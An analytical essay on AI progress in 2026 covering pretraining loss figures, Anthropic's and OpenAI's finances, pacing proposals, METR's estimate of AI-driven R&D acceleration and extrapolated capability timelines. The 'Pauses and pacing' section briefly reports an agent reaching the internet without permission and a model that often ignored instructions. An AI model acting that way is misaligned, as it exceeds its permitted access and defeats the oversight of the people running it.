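When the press reported a wall in late 2024, no lab had published the losses that could have settled the question. OpenAI published such losses on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity (another name for the loss in the scaling laws) of its base models, which have only been through pretraining. OpenAI measured it on a fixed snapshot of company code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are lower than Chinchilla's.

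| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 44% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives the Microsoft figure and describes how loss changed across models. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. GPT-4.5 did clearly better, about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. Loss fell quickly from GPT-5.3 onward, and a newer internal model is ahead of GPT-6.2.

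The larger pretraining run behind GPT-4.5 lowered the loss, which counts against the idea that scaling had stopped working. OpenAI then went back to base models barely better than GPT-4's and got most of its progress in 2025 from RL and longer reasoning. The fall in loss in 2026 also suggests that a shortage of text has not yet stopped pretraining from improving, at least for code.

How much effective compute the fall represents depends on the lowest loss anyone could reach, which is unknown. A rough estimate is possible by assuming that the removable part of the loss falls as compute to the power −0.18, as in DeepMind's corrected formula. If a perfect predictor would still score 0.4 on this code, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes 7 times the effective compute. If it would score 0.6, the factor is about 40, and at 0.65 about 120. Growth of 15-fold a year would have multiplied effective compute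 by about 3,400 in three years. OpenAI's pretraining therefore seems to have grown more slowly than the usual trends imply, which fits the smaller run behind GPT-5. However, the exponent comes from DeepMind's training text and may be different for code.

The flat stretch may also be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a model's losses on a file add up to 250, its average loss is 1.0 when the file is cut into 250 tokens and 1.09 when it is cut into 230 longer ones, though the model predicts the file equally well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. He also reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it held out only a small amount of data for testing. Microsoft's score is comparable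 because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and test data, with OpenAI's permission.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports further weaknesses that Pachocki himself lists. One is that reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Another is that OpenAI learned only afterwards which abilities appeared at which loss, so its expectation for the range from 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation not based on a mechanism.

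OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki nevertheless thinks AI could produce a very large number of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

### Who pays

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew the labs' finances mainly from leaks. Anthropic then published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, so revenue grew 9-fold in 2024 and 12-fold in 2025. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that an updated filing put revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025.

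Subtracting one period's figure from another's gives the quarterly figures. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the exact figure from the prospectus for the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | The same growth kept up for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | $2.1 billion | – | – |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3-fold | 26-fold |
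| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4-fold | 36-fold |
| July to September 2026 | $16.9 billion | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold |

In spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic would keep growing tenfold a year after catching up with OpenAI, or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. Third-quarter figures suggest slower growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz blames weak model releases and perhaps the season, and expects growth to pick up again, but one quarter is too little evidence to tell whether the slowdown will last.

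OpenAI has published no such accounts, and the figures reported for it are unaudited. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade* cites a press report that OpenAI had $6.7 billion in revenue and a $12.3 billion operating loss in its second quarter. In October, an unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

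Anthropic reported a loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94.3 billion of it is an accounting effect. Investors held notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The company made an operating profit of almost $1 billion in the second quarter.

Anthropic's commitments to buy compute are a better guide to the future. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts them at $895.4 billion, of which about $70 billion falls due within 12 months. That is about as much as Anthropic's annual revenue, which is $68 billion at the third quarter's rate. Spread over the following six years, the rest would come to about $138 billion a year, and revenue would have to double and stay there to cover it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, by Mowshowitz's account, and the listing added about $79 billion, so it can pay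 for the next year or two even if revenue grows more slowly than expected.

Other companies borrow more of the money, and their lenders had become nervous by the autumn. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide sell-off of technology shares as investors doubted that data centres would pay off quickly enough and higher interest rates made them more cautious. The Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November. Two weeks later, investors still paid $81.3 billion for 5.8% of Anthropic.

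Simple arithmetic sets a firmer limit than investors' moods do. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. Suppose that spending on compute triples every year, starting either from Anthropic's $70 billion or from ten times that, which is closer to what the whole industry spends:

| Share of world output | Amount a year | Years from $70 billion | Years from $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | 2.6 | 0.5 |
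| 5% | $6 trillion | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| All of it | $120 trillion | 6.8 | 4.7 |

If the AI industry tripled its spending each year, it would be spending a tenth of everything the world produces by the middle of 2029. It could do that only if AI had already made the economy much larger. Otherwise, the tripling has to end within about two or three years. Carey made the same argument in 2018 about a faster trend, and growth later slowed.

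Progress would continue after spending stopped tripling each year. If spending stayed flat, a 30% yearly fall in the price of compute and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would still make effective compute grow 4.3-fold a year, doubling about every six months instead of every three. That may be optimistic, given how much past efficiency gains depended on growing scale.

### Pauses and pacing

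Companies can also choose to slow down. In September 2026 OpenAI partly suspended training of its most advanced systems after an agent reached the internet without permission, and it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model often ignored instructions. But the curve OpenAI published in November ends with an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2. OpenAI may have trained that model before the suspension, though its figures show no sign of a long interruption.

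Dario Amodei asked for a broader slowdown on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to gain "even an extra year or two" for safety work before models reach critical levels of capability. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto describes Amodei's three stages: independent evaluators inside the labs, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement that includes China. Only the last two stages would slow progress directly.

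Anthropic's prospectus was more guarded, according to Mowshowitz, saying that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would take as long as necessary over training and deployment.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the essay, adds that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

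A six-week delay makes little difference to a forecast. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a lab that is six weeks late has a horizon 23% shorter than it would otherwise have had. Nearly nine such delays would be needed to add up to a year, and every leading lab would have to delay too. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Amodei's proposed law could do more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days. If a lab produced a new generation every six months and could do nothing toward the next one during the wait, 60 to 90 days would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months and slow progress by a quarter to a third. A 14-day wait would slow it by about 7%. These are upper limits,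 since researchers can keep working with the previous model in the meantime. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also argues that Anthropic drives its competitors to go faster by racing alongside them, which would offset some of the delay.

Pachocki has proposed a different way to slow development, in which no lab would cross a set level of log-perplexity until researchers can monitor AI behaviour better. This would limit pretraining directly, but no other developer had agreed to a limit when he published the proposal.

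The US government has declined to impose a slowdown, which President Trump rejected by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Congress elected in November may be more willing, but Rob Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If Democrats hold 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, as he expects, at least 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

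## 2026: AI speeds up the work of building AI

Labs buy their chips, power and data from other companies, but their own models now do a growing share of their research. A better model can write more of a lab's code and run more of its experiments, so the lab finds improvements sooner and builds an even better model earlier. If this feedback loop became strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating after spending on compute had stopped tripling every year.

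*When AI builds itself* reports that each of Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code are a poor measure of quality. Even if engineers did become eight times as productive at coding, research would speed up by much less.

### From more code to faster research

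Thomas Kwa (2026), first author of METR's paper on time horizons, worked out what the eightfold figure implies. The model is his own, and others at METR disagree with it. He divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and running experiments, and combines them with a formula that economists use for goods that need more than one input:

**output = codeᵝ × (other work)¹⁻ᵝ**

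β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at a half, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and AI helps with nothing else, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of 8⁰·⁵, or 2.83.

Kwa also varied how easily extra code can replace other work, and the plausible versions gave results between 2.75 and 3.07. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would spend fewer hours coding and more on the rest of the job, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good replacement, they are coding only about four times as fast but for nearly twice as long. He ruled out the extreme case in which code is worthless without a matching amount of other work, because code output could then never have more than doubled.

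Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Kwa takes a formula for this from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

**research speed = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × compute⁰·⁴⁵**

Labour here is the number of researchers multiplied by how much each gets done. With the same compute, Kwa's 2.83 gives research that runs 1.77 times as fast. The two formulas together show how much of a coding gain is lost on the way:

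| Code output | Output of one researcher | Research speed with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.5 times |

The 4.4 in the second row is Kwa's correction for wordy code. In METR's 2025 trial, by a rough estimate, developers wrote 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with before, and Kwa suspects some write more because it has become fun. But his 2.83 would rise to 3.22 if AI made the non-coding work just 1.3 times as fast. His central estimate for the help from coding agents is about 2.5, which Greenblatt's formula converts to research 1.7 times as fast.

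### When the loop sustains itself

A one-time gain of 1.7 would move a forecast forward without making progress accelerate further. For that, each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, even though researchers find the easy improvements first. A small extension of Greenblatt's formula gives the condition. Let D be the difficulty of the next doubling in algorithmic efficiency, L the research labour that people and AI supply together, and C the compute for experiments:

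**speed = L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵ / D**

Suppose that each doubling of efficiency yields AI that multiplies labour by l, and that it also makes the following doubling d times as difficult. If compute stays fixed, the next doubling comes sooner only when

**l⁰·⁵⁵ > d**

With an invented d of 1.5, the loop sustains itself if labour rises more than about 2.1-fold per doubling. The table starts from a doubling that takes a year:

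| Labour after each doubling | Time for successive doublings (months) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 14, 17, 21 | Progress slows |
| 2.1 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 4 times as much | 12, 8, 6, 4 | Growth without limit after about 40 months |

In practice, something would stop the growth in the last row, even if only the time a training run takes. l would probably not stay constant either. As long as people have to do part of the work, that part takes up a growing share of the total time as AI speeds up the rest, so better AI adds less. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists such hard-to-automate tasks as one possible constraint on OpenAI's progress. It also lists compute, which could become a tighter constraint as other limits ease.

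Compute has also been growing, tripling every year according to Kwa. By Greenblatt's formula, this makes research 1.6 times as fast each year, even without help from AI. A lab can therefore maintain or even increase its pace while its loop is too weak to sustain itself. Observed acceleration is not enough to show that the condition is met, because the condition also depends on d, which is much harder to observe.

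### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence from inside a lab on how AI speeds up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, efficiency gains and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

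METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

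The result depends partly on three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and the same pace before and after it. The internal models' scores are too high to fit that pattern.

METR guesses that AI causes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. An index growing at 1.9 times the old rate has an excess of 0.9, so AI's part would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1 + 0.72, or about 1.7 times the old rate. Both inputs are uncertain, and the answer changes a good deal with them:

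| Growth relative to the earlier rate | If AI causes half of the excess | If AI causes 80% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The central figure of 1.7 is close to the Kwa model's estimate for research speed. This agreement mildly supports both figures, since they start from different data. But Kwa's figure is for the spring, while METR's is for the autumn. Part of the index's growth also comes from larger training runs, which Kwa's calculation leaves out.

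METR looked for anything that would stop the acceleration within twelve months, including limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments and data. It saw no significant bottleneck, but admits that its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail and that it may have missed some bottlenecks. Anthropic's employees told METR that AI speeds research up mostly by assisting people, and that work AI does entirely on its own still contributes less. In the growth model, people are still part of L, so the finding doesn't show how large l will be once they become the limit.

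Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised an analysis from Anthropic "in the coming weeks".

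### How close Anthropic was to its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy treats a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress, caused by AI, as a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview's effect as "well short" of that. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an acceleration above two plausible. Using the same private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models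 of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said the public report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold.

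The two estimates, 1.97 and "just below two", differed little. The public wording hid how close the company was to its own threshold. Kwa worries instead that a lab that waits for this threshold, a doubling of research speed, would already have handed nearly all of its researchers' coding to AI. By Greenblatt's formula, AI can double research speed only by making researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which Kwa thinks would basically require it to do more than 90% of their coding.

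### Catching up, or speeding up

A lab that starts behind its rivals can improve faster than them for a while, because it can copy methods they have shown to work. Todd raised this possibility about Mythos months before METR's study. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up.

The size of the acceleration helps test whether Anthropic was just catching up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a reader who redrew METR's chart (dprkay, 2026) puts the slope of Anthropic's recent trend at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9, the size of the acceleration, gives an earlier rate of about 15, close to the 14 that Epoch AI finds for the frontier as a whole. Anthropic therefore gained about 14 more points in a year than it would have at its old pace, which is roughly a year of ordinary frontier progress if the two indexes use similar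 points. For catching up to explain all of that, Anthropic must have been about a year behind in October 2025. It was not that far behind in software, since Claude Opus 4.6 led METR's time horizons four months later, but it may have been further behind in the other subjects the index covers. Catching up seems to explain some of the excess well, but probably not all of it.

METR's own comparison supports the same conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR suggests two possible reasons for the difference: the scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

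dprkay suggests a compromise between a single jump and a steady acceleration. The redrawn chart fits a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. If the jump came from an unusually large model, a forecaster should extend only the slope of 1.63. The choice makes little difference to the next few months, and the redrawn lines leave out one of Anthropic's model families, so the data can't settle it.

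According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano raise the more general objection that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That answers Todd's suggestion that Anthropic had brought progress forward with one very large training run, but training compute is only one input. Anthropic could also have run more experiments, hired more researchers or bought more data. METR saw figures on several of these and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though it granted that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of its reasons are in passages that Anthropic removed.

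OpenAI's index is harder to reconcile with a strong feedback loop. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, yet its internal version of the ECI has risen only 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend. If AI assistance alone could nearly double a lab's pace, the index should have risen faster. The speedup may have started later at OpenAI, since most of the growth in its use of agents came after May 2026, and a rate averaged over more than a year would barely reflect such a recent change. OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning in the summer, which may have slowed its progress. Or Anthropic's models may be more useful for research. A longer series from OpenAI would help separate these explanations, because a late start would produce a steeper slope in 2027.

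METR restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and in its November tests models were still weak at work that needs judgment. Choosing a research direction needs judgment, so the index could rise twice as fast while this skill, which limits how much AI can speed up AI research, improved more slowly. Mowshowitz replies that METR could publish only part of its argument, and that METR implies it saw a stronger one. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes a wishful reading of the data less likely. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

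### What researchers think AI is worth

Lab employees report much larger gains than these when asked directly. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, the median answer was 4 times as much output with AI. According to The Indian Express, by the autumn users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would make research 2.1 times as fast, and a true twelvefold gain would make it 3.9 times as fast.

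Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if the lower figure were right, Anthropic would be indifferent between its present position and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes that as very unlikely. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also judged the survey weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier studies had shown that calibrated answers are hard to get. In METR's 2025 trial, for example, developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

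Honest answers can also mislead. Someone who builds ten dashboards in the time one used to take is ten times as productive at building dashboards, but may have needed only one. Tom Cunningham calls tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick "Cadillac tasks", and Kwa argues that the speed-up on them always overstates the gain in value.

OpenAI avoided part of this problem by asking 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. These answers suggest that researchers think their team would be about as well off with agents and either of these cuts as with full resources and no agents. If 60% of the people can do the same work with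 agents, the agents multiply labour by 1/0.6, or 1.7, and Greenblatt's formula gives research 1.3 times as fast. The answer about compute implies a smaller speedup, about 1.2 times.

These answers are hypothetical too, and a team can lose its least useful 40% without losing 40% of its output, so the true gain could be lower still. But the gain they imply is much closer to OpenAI's modest index growth than a twelvefold gain would be. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports another small poll, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This is also compatible with a modest effect on the whole team.

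### OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own work

OpenAI published its second report on research acceleration, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November 2026. It estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. According to Help Net Security, in the earlier data from September, people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

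The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for whole categories, and the Russian and Spanish news reports add several narrower tasks:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (whole category) | 69% |
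| Analysis (whole category) | 58% |
| Research infrastructure (whole category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The lowest figure doesn't fit well with the idea that agents do well wherever a computer can check the result, because code that serves a model to users either works or fails, and a program can measure how fast it runs. The work may be hard because the existing system is large and a change can break many things, which also made METR's open-source projects hard for AI in 2025. The 29% for environments matters more to the feedback loop, because labs need a supply of good environments for reinforcement learning.

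OpenAI warns that researchers changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved, which could bias the trend in either direction. If researchers learned to choose tasks that suit an agent, part of the rise in success came from their choices rather than from better models. If they began to delegate harder tasks of the same length, the trend understates how much the models improved.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. At the 90th percentile, it would have cost $23,000. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher every day, eleven times as much as in May. An agent's day of work must be worth less than a person's, because otherwise each researcher would be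 doing the work of nearly seven people, which doesn't fit the trades in OpenAI's survey. Researchers say that agents still lack research taste and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

OpenAI also asked who had the central ideas behind its newest models. Pretraining researchers credited people with all of the ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said that his main idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited every idea to people. A handful of interviews can't establish a trend, but they offer some evidence about ideas, which the coding figures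 don't measure. One of the pretraining researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic's figures measure something different and sound more advanced. Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware, which notes that nobody has audited the figure. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated, using ratings by its own models, that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. However, the share of work that AI leads can rise a long way before research speeds up in proportion.

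### Naam's gap between benchmarks and real work

Naam used the labs' own data to question the time horizons behind many forecasts. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. He gets about nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon. He then uses the models' ECI scores to predict their 80% horizons on METR's scale, and gets about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google. These are 33 and 41 times as long as his estimates from the labs' data.

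Naam reached his 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure, on the assumption that a certain share of the recorded failures came from broken tools or from the ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers sometimes give agents. METR, by contrast, tries to give models tasks that a person can complete. Naam says that changing the assumed share has little effect on any of his overall conclusions. Without the adjustment, the gap would be wider.

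Other differences make the gap look larger than it is. METR's human times come from people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own engineers, and Naam allows for a gap of up to tenfold. If OpenAI's time estimates describe its own researchers, adjusting for a 5- to 18-fold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold. The nine hours is also a prediction from a rule that Naam's source fitted to earlier models, so error in the rule could explain some of the remaining gap.

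A fixed gap would push back the forecast date without changing the forecast rate of progress. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at 3.6 months each. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Suppose that a typical task in the two-to-four-hour group takes 2.8 hours and one in the next group 5.7 hours, and fit METR's logistic curve through the two points for each month:

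| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours | 5 months |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured by the length of task they could complete with 50% success, OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast on real work as models did on benchmarks. At 80% success, they barely improved, as Naam says. The results differ because the October curve of success rate against task length is flatter. Agents became much better at long tasks, but their failures on short ones did not fall as much as METR's benchmark would suggest. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend each curve far below two hours, where the data begin. A change in which tasks researchers delegate could also flatten the curve by itself.

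Which of the two rows matters more for the feedback loop depends on how a lab uses its agents. A researcher who can quickly tell good work from bad can start several attempts and keep one that succeeds, so a 50% success rate is already useful. If checking takes nearly as long as doing the job, an agent that fails one time in five may save little time, and Naam's slower trend is the better guide.

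## December 2026: what dates the present trends give under different assumptions

Because AI does better on benchmarks than on real work, a forecaster can start from two very different figures. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed half the time on work that takes a person about a week of working hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks, agents reach 80% success only on jobs that take a person about 16 minutes. A forecaster can turn either figure into a date by choosing a threshold and a doubling time.

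The work-week figure, 40 hours, comes from Faisal's account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR. Naam reports that Todd made a similar estimate, 30 to 40 hours, from Anthropic's internal index. The 16 minutes is Naam's adjusted figure for OpenAI. The table uses two thresholds, the 167-hour work-month that Kwa and colleagues chose and a 2,000-hour work-year. It also uses two doubling times, METR's latest of 3.6 months and the seven months that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

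| Start | Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% on METR's tasks (September 2026) | Work-month | 2.1 | 7 months (April 2027) | 14 months (November 2027) |
| 40 hours at 50% on METR's tasks (September 2026) | Work-year | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (December 2029) |
| 16 minutes at 80% on OpenAI's tasks (October 2026) | Work-month | 9.3 | 33 months (July 2029) | 65 months (March 2032) |
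| 16 minutes at 80% on OpenAI's tasks (October 2026) | Work-year | 12.9 | 46 months (August 2030) | 90 months (April 2034) |

These dates are calculated by extending each trend unchanged until it crosses a threshold, and they are not anyone's forecast. The dates for OpenAI's tasks also assume that benchmark doubling times apply to real work, which is disputed. Naam's main objection is that AI performance is improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks.

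The two starting points differ by a factor of 150, or 7.2 doublings. About two of those doublings come from requiring 80% success instead of 50%, since Naam puts the benchmark's 80% horizon at about nine hours. The other five come from the gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's work.

### Which assumptions cost months and which cost years

Each row below changes one assumption and gives the resulting delay:

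| Change | Extra doublings | Delay at 3.6 months each | Delay at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting horizon is 2.3 times too high | 1.2 | 4 months | 8 months |
| The benchmark start requires 80% success, not 50% | 2.2 | 8 months | 15 months |
| The threshold is a work-year, not a work-month | 3.6 | 13 months | 25 months |
| Real work stays 33 times behind the benchmark | 5.0 | 18 months | 35 months |
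| The threshold is a 40-year career, not a work-year | 5.3 | 19 months | 37 months |

Measurement error in the starting horizon moves the date by months, as does the required success rate unless doublings are slow. The threshold and the gap between benchmarks and real work can move it by one to three years. Changing the doubling time from 3.6 to 7 months delays a work-year horizon by 19 months from the benchmark start and by 44 months from the real-work start. At the faster rate, the benchmark horizon would reach a whole career (80,000 hours) in December 2029, the same month it would reach a single work-year at the slower rate.

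The doubling time depends a good deal on the years a forecaster uses. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At these rates, 40 hours would grow to a work-year by December 2029, July 2029 and October 2028, respectively.

The recent rate has so far been a better guide than the long-run trend. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 40 hours, which was the top of her range, and she had given only a 20% chance to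 anything higher.

But the fast rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, puts the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, up from roughly threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (RL) takes up a sizable share of compute and labs can no longer increase it so cheaply. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months until the end of 2027 and every seven months after that, it reaches a work-year in September 2028 from the benchmark start, only four months later than without the slowdown. From the real-work start, it gets there in early 2033, a delay of two and a half years, because most of the doublings are still to come when the pace changes.

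### Whether a doubling is always the same amount of progress

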